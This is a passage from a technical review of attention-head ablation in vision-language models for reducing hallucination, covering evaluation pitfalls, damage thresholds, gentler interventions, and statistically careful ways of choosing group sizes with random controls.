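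Perplexity and divergence are usually calculated on a fixed text, so the ablated model never has to continue from its own mistakes, and a tendency to get stuck in a loop may go unnoticed. Calculating perplexity on the model's own answers can be even more misleading, because a sentence repeated many times is very easy to predict and therefore gets a low perplexity.

Caption-overlap scores compare the text a model generates with reference descriptions. BLEU measures how many of the model's short word sequences also occur in the references, and ROUGE and METEOR are related scores. Scrambled text scores badly, but a false number lowers the score no more than any other unmatched word. A good description can also score badly if it includes details missing from the references. This probably explains much of why the unmodified LLaVA-1.5-7B has a BLEU score of only 17.9 out of 100 on the COCO photographs.

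Yang and colleagues had two doctoral students and an undergraduate rate 500 responses per method from 1 to 5. With the adaptive intervention, the score for avoiding hallucinations rose from 3.25 to 3.87, while the score for quality fell from 3.99 to 3.85. They don't report how closely the raters agreed, so the 0.14 drop in quality might be chance. But BLEU also fell, by 0.1 on COCO and by 1.5 (from 24.6 to 23.1) on Nocaps, which contains objects that COCO lacks. The larger drop on Nocaps suggests that the intervention does slightly damage general generation, and that testing on COCO alone would miss most of the damage.

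### Why short tests can hide the damage

*CausalLens* (2026) describes POPE as drawing 500 images from each of three datasets. To answer a POPE question correctly, a model only has to give the correct word, "yes" or "no", a higher probability than the other. An ablation can therefore weaken the signal from the image a great deal before the model's answer changes.

A long answer needs many word choices to be right. Suppose an ablation raises the chance of a serious error at each word from 1 to 2 per cent. A one-word answer is then right 98 per cent of the time instead of 99, but the chance that a 75-word answer has no serious error falls from 47 to 22 per cent. This assumes that errors are independent, which they may not be. Once the model has named an object that isn't there or repeated a phrase, those words become part of its input and can lead to further errors.

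The waterlily study's results fit this pattern only weakly. After the ablation, POPE scores rose by one point in both Qwen2-VL and Janus-Pro, while scores on MM-Vet, which uses open-ended questions, fell by 1.1 and 1.7 points. LLaVA-OneVision's scores barely changed on either benchmark. Yang and colleagues found a similar difference. Their adaptive intervention raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on MME, another set of yes-or-no questions, from 1,792 to 1,812, but raters found its descriptions slightly worse.

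A total score can also rise even when scores for individual skills fall. On MM-Vet, the adaptive intervention raised MiniGPT-4's total from 22.2 to 23.8 because the model did better on spatial questions and at reading text in images. But its knowledge score fell from 17.5 to 16.1, and its language generation score fell slightly.

Shanbhag and colleagues ranked PaliGemma-3B's heads by attention to image tokens and suppressed the top ones, using several group sizes. They compared the effects on captioning and question answering. The table gives the percentages of captions and answers that a larger model, Gemma-3-12b-it, judged accurate.

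| Heads suppressed | Captions | Answers to questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83 | 68 |
| 5 | 81 | 72 |
| 10 | 78 | 72 |
| 20 | 66 | 68 |

Removing 20 heads lowered the caption score by 17 points but left the question-answering score unchanged. With 100 to 200 samples, each percentage has a standard error of roughly 3 to 5 points. The 17-point fall is therefore probably real, but the caption falls at five and ten heads and the small rise in question answering could all be chance.

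PaliGemma-3B's language model has 144 heads, so 20 heads are about 14 per cent of them, a much larger share than in the waterlily study. The experiment also has no random-head control, so removing any 20 heads might have had the same effect.

The evidence from the judge is also hard to interpret. The researchers note that the ablated model more often gave plausible answers that didn't fit the picture, which is hard to reconcile with its steady accuracy on questions. They also list group sizes of 5, 20 and 50 in the method but report percentages for 5, 10 and 20. The study therefore gives a reason to test long answers separately, but it doesn't provide a reliable estimate of how many heads can be removed without damage.

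### How damage grows with the number of heads

Yang and colleagues tested groups of up to 40 heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B and up to 20 in MiniGPT-4. For each model, they measured BLEU and the share of mentioned objects that were invented. Larger groups reduced hallucinations further, but beyond a certain size BLEU began to fall. They chose 20 heads for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 10 for MiniGPT-4 as the best trade-off.

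MiniGPT-4 has as many heads as LLaVA-1.5-7B, so the number of heads doesn't explain the difference. Yang and colleagues point out that fewer heads stand out in MiniGPT-4's ranking. Only ten are strong candidates for removal, so removing more would mostly take out heads that contribute little to hallucination but may still be useful for other things.

These numbers don't apply to full head removal, which would also remove the image information a head passes on. Damage might then begin with fewer than 20 heads removed.

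*Unveiling Visual Perception in Language Models*, by Bi, Guo and colleagues (2024), reports a steeper decline. They looked for "visual heads" and ranked them by how much attention each gave to the image and how narrowly it focused. They then masked heads in the first third of the layers and tested two LLaVA models on several benchmarks. The table shows the baseline accuracy and the drop for each group. MMBench consists of multiple-choice questions about images.

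| Early heads masked | LLaVA-1.6, MMBench | LLaVA-1.6, POPE | LLaVA-1.5, MMBench | LLaVA-1.5, POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 75.4 | 85.3 | 77.6 | 85.5 |
| Top 10 | −9.7 | −16.1 | −8.3 | −10.4 |
| Top 20 | −27.6 | −41.5 | −27.9 | −29.7 |
| Top 30 | −61.7 | −66.1 | −62.3 | −55.8 |
| Top 50 | −70.7 | −75.2 | −71.6 | −69.9 |
| 50 others | −10.2 | −16.1 | −5.9 | −2.8 |
| 80 others | −28.4 | −41.5 | −41.3 | −55.4 |
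| 100 others | −61.5 | −65.6 | −64.0 | −74.1 |

The decline in accuracy is more of an S-shape, although Bi and colleagues describe it as nearly linear. On MMBench, removing the first ten heads from LLaVA-1.6 lowered accuracy by about 1 point per head, the next ten by 1.8 and the ten after that by 3.4. The last twenty lowered it by only 0.5 per head, because there was little accuracy left to lose.

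With 50 heads masked, LLaVA-1.6 answered only about 10 per cent of POPE's yes-or-no questions correctly, if the drops are percentage points. A model that couldn't see the image but still guessed "yes" or "no" would be right about half the time. LLaVA-1.6 had therefore probably stopped giving usable answers, so its score mainly reflected whether it could still respond.

The exact numbers need caution because the baselines listed for LLaVA-1.6 appear almost unchanged under LLaVA-1.5 in another table of the same paper, so at least one set of labels is probably wrong. Some results in the LLaVA-1.6 column also repeat exactly. For example, masking the top 10 heads and masking 50 other heads both lowered the POPE score by 16.07 points, and masking the top 20 and masking 80 others both lowered it by 41.47. The LLaVA-1.5 figures for other heads don't have this problem, and they show the sharpest change.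 Masking 50 other heads lowered the POPE score by 2.8 points, while masking 80 lowered it by 55.4.

Bi and colleagues deliberately removed heads that attend strongly to images, and then tested the models on images. So even if their numbers are right, they don't show how many hallucination heads can safely be removed together. The results are better evidence that a model can tolerate losing many heads and then fail over a fairly narrow range of further removals.

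### What could cause a sharp threshold

Part of the sharpness may come from using accuracy as the score, because accuracy can drop steeply even when every removed head does the same harm. In an invented example, suppose the right answer leads the best wrong answer by 4 logits on average, with a standard deviation of 1 across questions, and each removed head reduces that lead by 0.2. If the leads follow a bell curve, accuracy is about 98 per cent with ten heads removed, 50 per cent with twenty and 2 per cent with thirty.

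An easy way to test this explanation is to record the log-probability of the right answer at every group size. A steady decline would mean that the threshold comes mostly from the way answers are scored, while a sudden fall would point to a cause in the model. None of the three sweeps reports these log-probabilities.

Generation could also collapse once the removed group includes a universal head, one that every input uses, like those Bair and colleagues found in text models. Yang and colleagues suggest a similar role for the head in LLaVA-1.5-7B that attends to text without affecting hallucination, but they didn't test how removing it affects fluency. No study has shown that removing a universal head causes the collapse in Qwen2-VL or in the LLaVA models that Bi and colleagues studied.

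**Early layers.** Bi and colleagues found that masking heads did more damage in early layers, where the effects reach every later layer. In the results labelled LLaVA-1.6, masking the top 20 visual heads lowered the MMBench score by 27.9 points in the first third of the layers, 11.0 in the middle third and 4.4 in the last. Masking 20 random heads lowered it by 3.2 points in the first third and 0.6 in the last. Position therefore matters even for random heads, but in the early layers the choice of heads mattered much more. In the last third, up to 100 heads could be removed without much loss.

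Shanbhag and colleagues measured how much each layer of PaliGemma-3B changes the vectors in the residual stream. The first layer changes both image and text tokens a lot, and the following layers change them little until layer 7, so damage in the first layer could be hard to correct soon afterwards. But a large change isn't necessarily an important one. Although an early position can amplify damage, it doesn't make damage inevitable, since LLaVA-OneVision lost seven first-layer heads without collapsing.

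**Attention sinks.** A head's attention weights must sum to one, even when no token is useful to it. Many heads then put most of their weight on an attention sink, a token with little meaning that is often at the start of the input. Yang and colleagues excluded the system prompt from their attention measurements for this reason.

Removing one head doesn't directly change where the other heads attend. But if several early heads help later ones identify the sink, removing them together could shift unused attention from the sink to other tokens. The later heads would then add irrelevant information to the residual stream at many positions at once. This would explain why the damage spreads to unrelated tasks, but it is conjecture. A researcher could test it by measuring how much attention later heads give to the sink before and after the collapse.

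The output that replaces an ablated head's own may be unlike anything the later layers received in training. This is part of the spoofing that Li and Janson measured in GPT-2 small. Whether any resulting harm grows suddenly with group size is a separate question.

Mean ablation over token positions makes an extreme output from one head unlikely, because the mean of several weighted averages of values is itself a weighted average of values. But replacing the outputs of ten heads can still produce an abnormal combination, because the ten vectors may never have occurred together even if each is ordinary. For example, the image's contribution may be far too strong at a position that should contain a word.

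A fine-tuning experiment by Yang and colleagues offers some indirect support. They retrained only the query and key matrices of the hallucination heads, which changes how a head weights its values but not how it computes them. When they also trained the value matrices, text quality fell and the share of invented objects apparently rose to about 21 per cent, compared with 13.3 per cent in the original model. They suspect that changing the values disrupts the directions that the rest of the model relies on. The result fits that explanation, but training more parameters can also go wrong for other reasons.

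### Do gentler interventions move the threshold?

A researcher can weaken or strengthen a head instead of removing it. Multiplying its output by a factor $g$ changes the residual stream to

$$\hat{Z}_g = \hat{Z} + (g-1)\,\text{head}_i(Z)\,W_i^O .$$

Zero ablation corresponds to $g = 0$ and the unmodified model to $g = 1$. Halving a head's output changes the residual stream half as much as removing the head. If the damage comes from the total size of the change, the model should tolerate having more heads weakened than removed, although weakening a head will probably also bring less benefit than removing it.

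Yang and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that a gentler method can help. They compared two versions of their intervention on the same heads. Full deactivation always sets a head's attention to text to zero, while adaptive deactivation does so only at words where that attention exceeds a threshold (0.4 for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 0.5 for MiniGPT-4). With 20, 25, 30 and 35 heads, the adaptive version gave a better trade-off between reducing hallucinations and keeping the BLEU score high.

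This suggests that some of the damage comes from intervening at words where a head was doing no harm. A head may make the model more likely to mention a bench that isn't in the image at one word, then help it finish the sentence at the next. The adaptive version can keep the head active at the second word. Even then, BLEU falls once the group becomes too large. The adaptive version also needs explicit attention weights, which FlashAttention, a common memory-saving method, doesn't provide.

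Sarkar, Che and colleagues (2025) introduce SPIN in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models through Image-Guided Head Suppression*. For each text token, SPIN keeps the $K$ heads in each layer that attend most to the image and suppresses the rest. They report that it reduced hallucination scores by a factor of up to 2.7 while maintaining F1. F1 combines precision (the share of the model's positive answers or mentioned objects that are correct) with recall (the share of the true ones it finds), so a model can't improve it just by saying less.

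SPIN never removes a head for the whole answer, which should make it less likely to disable something the model always needs. However, attention weights are a poor guide to which heads are harmful, as Yang and colleagues warned. F1 also wouldn't detect clumsy or repetitive writing, so the result shows only that a model can keep its accuracy on objects when the suppressed heads vary from token to token.

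Tang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) introduced VisFlow in *Not All Tokens and Heads Are Equally Important*. VisFlow keeps the heads but changes where they attend. It strengthens attention to important parts of the image and weakens heads that focus too much on the system prompt or on neighbouring words. The paper reports fewer hallucinations across several models. If the system prompt works as an attention sink, this result suggests that a model can tolerate some loss of attention to the sink. It doesn't show what would happen if the sink stopped working entirely.

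An alternative to removing heads is to strengthen useful ones. In *Reallocating Attention Across Layers to Reduce Multimodal Hallucination*, Lu, Chu and colleagues (2025) amplify early heads that attend to the image and deeper heads that attend to text. In Ocean-R1, a reasoning model based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they multiplied the outputs of these two groups by 1.16 and 1.30, respectively. Multiplying a head's output by 1.30 changes the residual stream 30% as much as removing the head would. Across three models and five benchmarks, accuracy rose by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

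Amplifying too many heads can also reduce performance. In Ocean-R1, the method worked best when it strengthened about 6 per cent of the heads, and the results gradually became worse as that share grew to about 18 per cent. In a model with 784 heads, those shares are about 50 and 140 heads. These groups are far larger than those in the ablation studies, but this doesn't show that amplification is safer per head, because Lu and colleagues chose different heads, changed them much less and measured accuracy on reasoning benchmarks, not the quality of long descriptions.

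They also argue that small changes to heads compound across layers. They didn't measure this directly, but one of their results shows that the effects of changing different groups of heads aren't additive. On a mathematics benchmark, R1-Onevision scored 33.5 per cent without amplification. Amplifying only the text-focused heads lowered the score to 29.6, and amplifying only the image-focused heads left it almost unchanged at 33.9, but amplifying both raised it to 39.1. Testing each group separately would therefore have missed the best combination.

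Targeted fine-tuning harmed writing quality the least of the methods Yang and colleagues tested, but it changes the model's weights and so isn't an ablation. They trained the top 30 heads of LLaVA-1.5-7B and the final word-prediction layer for 200 steps, with a penalty on attention to text. The share of COCO descriptions with an invented object fell from 51.8 to 35.0 per cent, a smaller drop than adaptive deactivation achieved. BLEU rose from 17.9 to 18.8, and raters scored the quality at 4.01, compared with 3.99 for the original model. Unlike a fixed ablation, training allowed the heads to adjust together, and its next-word objective penalised changes that made the text worse.

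## Choosing the group size: sweeps, random controls and held-out data

Whichever intervention a researcher uses, someone has to decide how many heads it should cover. The waterlily study tested four sizes and took the one with the highest flip rate. That rule ignores general damage, and its choice can depend on a single sample. A more careful procedure has six steps:

1. Divide the images into a ranking set, a selection set and a reporting set, keeping all prompts about the same image together.
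2. Rank the heads on the ranking set.
3. On the selection set, remove the top $m$ heads for every $m$ from 1 up to a maximum, and measure the benefit each time. Measure general damage on unrelated inputs.
4. Discard every size whose damage could exceed a limit chosen before the sweep.
5. Find the remaining size with the largest benefit, then take the smallest size that is statistically level with it.
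6. Test that one size on the reporting set and publish the result.

Let $B(m)$ be the benefit of removing $m$ heads, $D^{+}(m)$ the upper end of the 95 per cent interval for the damage, and $\delta$ the limit. The sizes that pass the damage test, and the best of them, are

$$\mathcal{A} = \{m : D^{+}(m) \le \delta\}, \qquad m_{\text{best}} = \arg\max_{m \in \mathcal{A}} B(m),$$

and the rule chooses

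$$\hat{m} = \min\bigl\{m \in \mathcal{A} : B(m_{\text{best}}) - B(m) \le 1.96\,\text{SE}(m)\bigr\},$$

where $\text{SE}(m)$ is the standard error of the difference between the two benefits. If no size passes the damage test, the right conclusion is that this ranking offers no acceptable group.

The share of correct answers to false prompts is a better choice for $B$ than the flip rate, which doesn't count correct answers that an ablation makes wrong. Under the rule, smaller groups are better because they leave more of the model intact, including functions that nobody tested.

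Researchers need to set the limit on acceptable decline before the sweep, because once they have seen the results they can choose a limit that admits the group size they prefer. Fluency, copying and accuracy on unrelated tasks each need their own limit. The limit should apply to the upper end of the confidence interval for the decline, because a small test can miss real damage. If a test on only 50 captions shows no decline, the true decline could still be several points.

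Ranking 784 heads on 350 samples with 75-token answers takes about 21 million forward passes. Testing every group size from 1 to 20 heads on the same samples takes about half a million, or 2.6 per cent as many. Compute is therefore no reason to skip sizes six to nine, where Qwen2-VL's flip rate collapsed, or to stop at ten while the other two models are still improving.

### A worked example

The numbers in this table are invented. The selection set has 400 false prompts, each about a different image, and the unmodified model answers 100 of them correctly. Damage is the drop in the share of ordinary image descriptions that raters find accurate and fluent, and the researcher allows a drop of at most 3 percentage points.

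| $m$ | Correct, of 400 | Damage in points (upper end) | Correct only with 6 heads removed | Correct only with $m$ removed | Shortfall from 6 heads, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 | 0.2 (1.1) | 124 | 8 | 29.0 ± 4.9 |
| 2 | 224 | 0.3 (1.3) | 64 | 12 | 13.0 ± 4.1 |
| 3 | 262 | 0.5 (1.6) | 24 | 10 | 3.5 ± 2.8 |
| 4 | 270 | 0.8 (2.0) | 17 | 11 | 1.5 ± 2.6 |
| 5 | 274 | 1.0 (2.3) | 12 | 10 | 0.5 ± 2.3 |
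| 6 | 276 | 1.4 (2.8) | – | – | – |
| 7 | 284 | 2.2 (3.8) | – | – | – |
| 8 | 290 | 3.9 (5.9) | – | – | – |
| 9 | 231 | 9.7 (12.5) | – | – | – |
| 10 | 120 | 18.0 (21.6) | – | – | – |

Removing eight heads gives the most correct answers, but removing seven or more exceeds the damage limit, so six is the best acceptable size. Removing four or five heads does statistically as well as removing six, while removing three falls short by 3.5 points, which is more than the margin of 2.8. The rule therefore chooses four heads, the smallest number that does statistically as well as six.

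Four heads count as statistically level, but their true shortfall could be as large as 4.1 points. With a smaller sample, more sizes would look level, so the rule would tend to choose groups that are too small. A researcher who can't accept a loss of more than 3 points can require the upper end of the shortfall to stay below 3. In the example, that rule chooses five heads, where the upper end is 2.8.

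Bair and colleagues used a looser version of the same idea to choose five heads for each skill. In Llama-3.1-8B, the damage to mathematics levelled off as they removed more heads, and removing just two lowered the GSM8K score by 35 points. They used five rather than two to allow for mistakes in the ranking. This is reasonable when the ranking is noisy and removing extra heads does little harm, but in Qwen2-VL, removing a few extra heads eliminated the whole benefit.

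### Sampling error and paired comparisons

In the waterlily study, Qwen2-VL's flip rates of 67.14 per cent with three heads removed and 66.86 with five probably differ by one sample out of 350. The sample size is an inference from rounding, since larger samples could give the same percentages, and the study's released code could settle it. If it is right, the standard error of a single flip rate is

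$$\sqrt{\frac{0.67 \times 0.33}{350}} \approx 0.025,$$

or 2.5 percentage points, which is about nine times the gap. The sweep therefore shows that ten heads are too many for Qwen2-VL, but it can't separate three from five. The proposed rule would still choose three, provided that three heads pass the damage test and no untested size does clearly better.

The rate for one head seems to come from the larger sample used for the single-head ranking. The jump from one head to three is far too large for this difference in samples to matter, but a sweep should use the same samples at every group size to allow a paired comparison.

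A paired comparison sets aside the samples on which two sizes give equally good answers. Let $b$ be the number of samples that only the first size gets right, $c$ the number that only the second gets right, and $n$ the total. The difference in accuracy and its standard error are

$$d = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \text{SE}(d) = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} .$$

The invented table uses this formula. Ignoring the pairing would give a margin of about 6.5 points for three heads instead of 2.8. Three heads would then seem as good as six, so the rule would choose a group that is probably too small.

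For Qwen2-VL, the published rates show only that $b - c = 1$. The two groups may differ on a single sample, or removing three heads may correct 20 samples that removing five misses, while removing five corrects 19 others. The standard error of the difference is 0.3 points in the first case and 1.8 in the second. Neither case gives any reason to call one group better, but they have different implications for the mechanism. In the second, removing the fourth and fifth heads as well changes many answers, but the gains and losses nearly cancel.

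Detecting a small difference between two group sizes takes many samples. If the two sizes give different outcomes on a tenth of the samples, a researcher needs about 870 samples to detect a true difference of 3 percentage points four times out of five. With 350 samples, the smallest difference they can detect this reliably is about 4.7 points.

These calculations treat every sample as independent, but the counting prompts share images. Each image appears with up to five overstated counts, so 350 samples could come from as few as 70 images. If the model's error on a picture of nine cats is hard to correct when the prompt mentions ten, it is probably also hard to correct when the prompt mentions eleven. With five prompts per image and a correlation of 0.5 between their outcomes (an invented figure), the standard error rises from 2.5 to 4.3 points. A researcher can account for this correlation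 by resampling whole images instead of single prompts when calculating the standard error.

The choice of heads also varies between searches. Bair and colleagues ran their search with three random seeds for each skill. In Qwen2.5-14B, removing the chosen five heads lowered the rate of swearing by 32.6 points on average, with a standard deviation of 30.2 between seeds, so the same method sometimes found the important heads and sometimes largely missed them. The standard error of one group's score doesn't include this variation. Measuring it requires repeating the ranking on other samples and rerunning the whole sweep.

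### Why the reported result needs its own data

The highest score in a sweep tends to be higher than that group size's true score, because luck helps determine which size scores highest. Suppose ten sizes are equally good and their measured rates have independent errors, each with a standard error of 2.5 points. The highest rate will then exceed the true rate by 3.8 points on average. Testing the sizes on the same samples correlates their errors, which reduces this bias. With a correlation of 0.8, the bias is 1.7 points.

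Choosing the heads creates the same problem on a larger scale, because only a few are selected from hundreds. A head whose removal flipped some answers by chance ranks too high, and testing the group on the same samples counts those chance flips again. The smaller gain on new images in the CLIP study by Lin and colleagues is probably an example of this.

The waterlily study tunes $m$ for each model, and its method description does not mention separate images for tuning and reporting. Picking the best of four sizes probably inflates the results by a point or two at most, which is negligible next to improvements of more than 30 points. The colour test also offers some protection, since its images were not used to choose the heads.

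CountBench is small for a three-way split. Qwen2-VL counts about 78 per cent of its 491 images correctly, so each set would have around 130 usable images and perhaps 360 hallucinations. One remedy is to rotate the sets so that every image is used once each for ranking, selection and reporting. Rotation also shows whether the chosen size is stable. If the three rounds give sizes of three, four and eight heads, recommending a single number would imply more precision than the data support.

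The reporting set can also test whether the result extends to a different kind of input. *MIB* provides public training, validation and test data for each task, plus a private test set that researchers can use only by submitting their results for scoring. In the task about Mary and John, the private sentences use names and objects that don't occur in the public training or test data. A similar test for hallucination would rank heads on waterlilies and cats, then report on objects that aren't in either earlier set.

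### Random groups as controls

A sweep compares groups from one ranking with each other. To test whether the ranking itself matters, a researcher also needs layer-matched random groups.

The most thorough use of such controls in vision-language models comes from Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* They studied heads that attend to the relevant part of a picture in Qwen3-VL-8B. Researchers usually find these heads with an attention score, and the score depends on choices that papers seldom compare. Kadir and Sonntag varied three of them:

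- The question either gave a position ("What is happening in the N-th panel from the left?") or named an object ("Find the truck.").
- They measured attention from the last token of the prompt, from the tokens of the question, or from the answer that the model wrote.
- The pictures were strips of six comic panels or six photographs.

Combining these choices gives 12 rankings. The comparison used the top 100 heads from each, about 9 per cent of the model's heads. Rankings from two random halves of the same data shared 96 to 99 of those 100 heads, but changing where attention was measured reduced the overlap to a median of 49. A sweep over $m$ therefore finds the best size for one ranking, and another reasonable ranking may need a different size.

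They then gave every group two tests. The masking test blocks a group's attention to the image while the model answers a multiple-choice question about it. Its score is the drop in the probability of the right answer, minus the corresponding drop for a mismatched picture that shows none of the four options. The steering test divides the image into four cells and forces the group to attend to one of them. Its score is the probability of the right answer when the group attends to the correct cell, minus the probability when it attends to a wrong one.

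For the controls, they counted how many of the 100 heads each layer contained and drew the same number at random from that layer's other heads. They repeated this 20 times for each group. If $r$ of the $R$ random groups score at least as high as the tested group, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{r+1}{R+1} .$$

With 20 random groups, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. This is below the usual threshold of 0.05 for a single test, but not after a correction for 12 tests, which multiplies the lowest p-value by 12. Kadir and Sonntag therefore drew 250 random groups for the two most promising rankings, which lowered the minimum to 0.004 and the corrected value to 0.048. A sweep of ten sizes, corrected in the same way, needs at least 200 random groups per size, while testing only the chosen size on the reporting set needs about 20.

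Masking some groups of heads had a clearly larger effect than masking random groups. The two strongest groups were chosen using questions that named an object, with attention measured from the question's tokens. Masking them lowered the probability of the right answer by 0.116 and 0.126, after subtracting the fall in the mismatched case. The corresponding averages for 250 random groups were 0.002 and −0.001, with a standard deviation of 0.007, so the two effects were 17 to 19 standard deviations above the random averages. No group chosen using attention from the last prompt token beat its random controls. The strongest ranking also had a smaller effect, 0.029, in Qwen2-VL-7B.

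Under steering, however, none of the 12 groups beat its layer-matched controls. The group with the strongest masking effect scored 0.148, compared with an average of 0.147 for its random groups. These tests used the steering strength from earlier work. In a small trial with much weaker steering, the two strongest groups scored 0.869 and 0.789 and beat all five of their random groups, so the original setting may be too strong to show a difference.

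### Why one random group is too few

Individual random groups scored from −0.34 to +0.84 in the steering test, although each came from the same layers as the group it was matched to. A researcher who drew only one random group would conclude that the chosen heads were special if it scored near −0.34, or useless if it scored near +0.84. According to Kadir and Sonntag, two earlier studies of visual heads each used only one random group.

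In the masking test, the random scores hardly varied, so a single draw would have been enough for the strongest groups, but only repeated draws could show this. Kadir and Sonntag used one random group per ranking when they tested five further models. In those tests, all 25 groups from the question or answer tokens had a stronger masking effect than their random counterparts. This consistency is encouraging, but a single draw doesn't show how far any one group lies outside the random range.

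The control must also change with $m$. Qwen2-VL's top three heads for prompt-induced hallucination include two from the first layer, while its top ten include five. A random control for three heads therefore can't show the effect of removing five arbitrary heads from the first layer. Testing 20 layer-matched groups of ten would help explain Qwen2-VL's collapse. Most of these groups would also ruin the answers if the cause were the number and position of the heads, but few would if it were something about the original ten. With 350 samples, this takes about half a million forward passes.

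A group of heads can beat every random group without having a reliable effect. With only 20 heads from the photograph ranking, the masking effect was 0.015, higher than in all 20 random groups, but its 95 per cent interval over the 400 questions ran from −0.011 to 0.041, which includes zero. The chosen heads mattered more than random ones on those questions, but a new set of questions might show no effect. An ablation study therefore needs both random groups and a large enough test set.

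### Controls that cause general damage

The mismatched pictures in the masking test were meant to control for general damage. They couldn't do so, because the unmodified model gave the right answer a probability of only 0.217 on those pictures, close to the 0.25 of random guessing, and a damaged model would score about the same. Any damage measure has this weakness if the original model scores at chance, so a researcher should check that score before relying on the measure.

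Kadir and Sonntag dealt with the problem by building groups that ought to cause general damage and giving them the same test.

| Group | Heads | Masking effect |
|---|---|---|
| Heads from the strongest photograph ranking | 100 | 0.125 |
| Heads that attend most to the first token | 100 | 0.007 |
| Heads that attend most to text | 100 | 0.005 |
| All heads in three neighbouring layers | 96 | −0.001 |
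| Random heads | 200 | 0.020 |
| Random heads | 400 | 0.025 |

Even 400 random heads had only a fifth of the effect of the 100 chosen ones. To confirm that masking these groups could do harm, the researchers blocked the heads' attention to text on questions that the model could answer without the picture. The probability of the right answer fell by 0.23 to 0.78 for every group except the heads that attend to the first token, where it fell by 0.012. Masking the 100 heads that attend most to the image also had no effect, so heavy attention to the picture doesn't explain the chosen heads' effect either.

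These results don't transfer directly to head ablation. The masking test stops a head from attending to the image but still lets it pass on information from the text, whereas ablation replaces the head's whole output. The large losses from blocking attention to text suggest that removing whole heads at random could have larger and more variable effects. The waterlily study found only small changes after removing random heads, but it removed at most ten. It is therefore unclear how many random groups a whole-head ablation needs, but a researcher can find out by drawing more groups until the spread of their scores stops changing.

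Kadir and Sonntag also swept the group size for the two strongest rankings:

| $m$ | Comic ranking | Photograph ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.036 | 0.015 |
| 40 | 0.045 | 0.026 |
| 60 | 0.041 | 0.029 |
| 100 | 0.116 | 0.126 |
| 140 | 0.204 | 0.092 |
| 160 | 0.160 | 0.145 |

Every group had a larger effect than all of its random controls, whose averages stayed within 0.002 of zero. The effect rose overall with group size, but fell between 140 and 160 heads in one ranking and between 100 and 140 in the other. Sampling error probably accounts for some of this decline, since the 95 per cent intervals are about 0.08 to 0.09 wide, and a paired comparison would show how much. A sweep of only 20, 100 and 160 heads would have shown a smooth rise in both rankings.

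### Scoring all sizes together

A researcher who wants to compare two ways of ranking heads doesn't have to choose a group size at all. *MIB* instead scores each method over many sizes. It works in the opposite direction from grouped ablation: it keeps a chosen part of the model, called a circuit, and ablates everything else. It measures the circuit's size as the share $q$ of the model's connections that it keeps. If $s$ is the score on the task, $N$ the full model and $\varnothing$ the model with everything ablated, the circuit's faithfulness is

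$$f(C_q) = \frac{s(C_q) - s(\varnothing)}{s(N) - s(\varnothing)} .$$

A value of 1 means that the circuit scores as well as the full model, and 0 means that it does no better than a model with nothing left. The benchmark then calculates two areas:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_q)\,dq, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \bigl|1 - f(C_q)\bigr|\,dq .$$

CPR is higher when a method finds circuits that perform well at many sizes, and CMD is lowest when the circuits behave like the full model. The two can disagree if ablation removes a part that made the right answer less likely, because $f$ can then rise above 1. This improves CPR but worsens CMD, since the circuit no longer matches the model's real behaviour. CPR is therefore better for finding parts that help with a task, and CMD is better for explaining everything the model does, including its mistakes.

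*MIB* measures faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the connections to all of them, and joins the points with straight lines. Half the sizes are at or below 2 per cent, but circuits with at least 20 per cent of the connections make up four fifths of the area under the curve. Ten heads are about 1 per cent of the heads in a 7B model, so the groups that matter for hallucination would barely affect an area taken over the whole range. Averaging the benefit over a short range, such as 1 to 20 heads, would work better.

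In the waterlily study, the average flip rate from one to ten heads, using linear interpolation between the four group sizes, is 73 per cent for LLaVA-OneVision, 68 for Janus-Pro and 46 for Qwen2-VL. The average reflects Qwen2-VL's collapse, which reporting only the best size would leave out. But a constant rate of 46 per cent would give the same average and call for a very different choice of $m$.

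The average also depends heavily on the missing results between five and ten heads, which no scoring rule can recover. It would be 32 per cent if Qwen2-VL's flip rate fell to its final level with the sixth head, and 60 per cent if the rate held until the tenth.

### Sweeping fractions of heads

Models with different numbers of heads are easier to compare if the sweep removes fractions of the heads. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, removed 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 15 and 20 per cent of the heads in text models. Their largest models have 576 heads, counting a head again each time the model reuses its layer, so the groups in those models ranged from 5 to 115 heads.

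The researchers wanted to separate two kinds of head that help a model learn from its prompt. Induction heads attend to what followed an earlier occurrence of the current word. Function-vector heads carry information about which task the examples in the prompt demonstrate. The same head can rank high for both, so removing the top induction heads might also remove some of the most important function-vector heads. To prevent this, the researchers excluded the top 2 per cent of function-vector heads before choosing the induction group, and did the reverse for the other group. They replaced the excluded heads with others from further down the ranking to keep the group size the same.

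Removing function-vector heads harmed tasks with ten worked examples more than removing induction heads did, but removing induction heads did more to reduce the benefit of a longer text. Models differed mainly when larger fractions of heads were removed, so a test at 1 per cent alone would have missed the pattern. At those larger fractions, models that had grown by copying layers, or that reused layers, lost more from removing induction heads than an ordinary model did.

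Kapl and colleagues used only sixteen random groups for the measure based on longer texts and three for the worked examples, so the lowest possible p-values under the formula above are 0.059 and 0.25. These groups give a rough idea of what removing arbitrary heads would do, but they can't establish that a particular group differs from chance.

These fractions are too coarse for choosing a group in a vision-language model. In a model with 784 heads, 1 per cent is 7 heads and 3 per cent is 23, so the sweep would skip the group of three heads that worked best in Qwen2-VL. Fractions are useful for comparing models, but a researcher looking for the best small group should vary the size by single heads.

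The exclusion step could be more useful for hallucination. Before building the group, a researcher could rank all heads by how much removing them harms ordinary text and exclude the top 2 per cent, about 15 heads. This would protect universal heads, but it could also exclude L0H3, the most effective head in both Qwen2-based vision models, which may itself be universal. Running the sweep with and without the exclusion would show how much of the benefit is lost by protecting these heads.

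## Telling a specialised circuit from a distributed one

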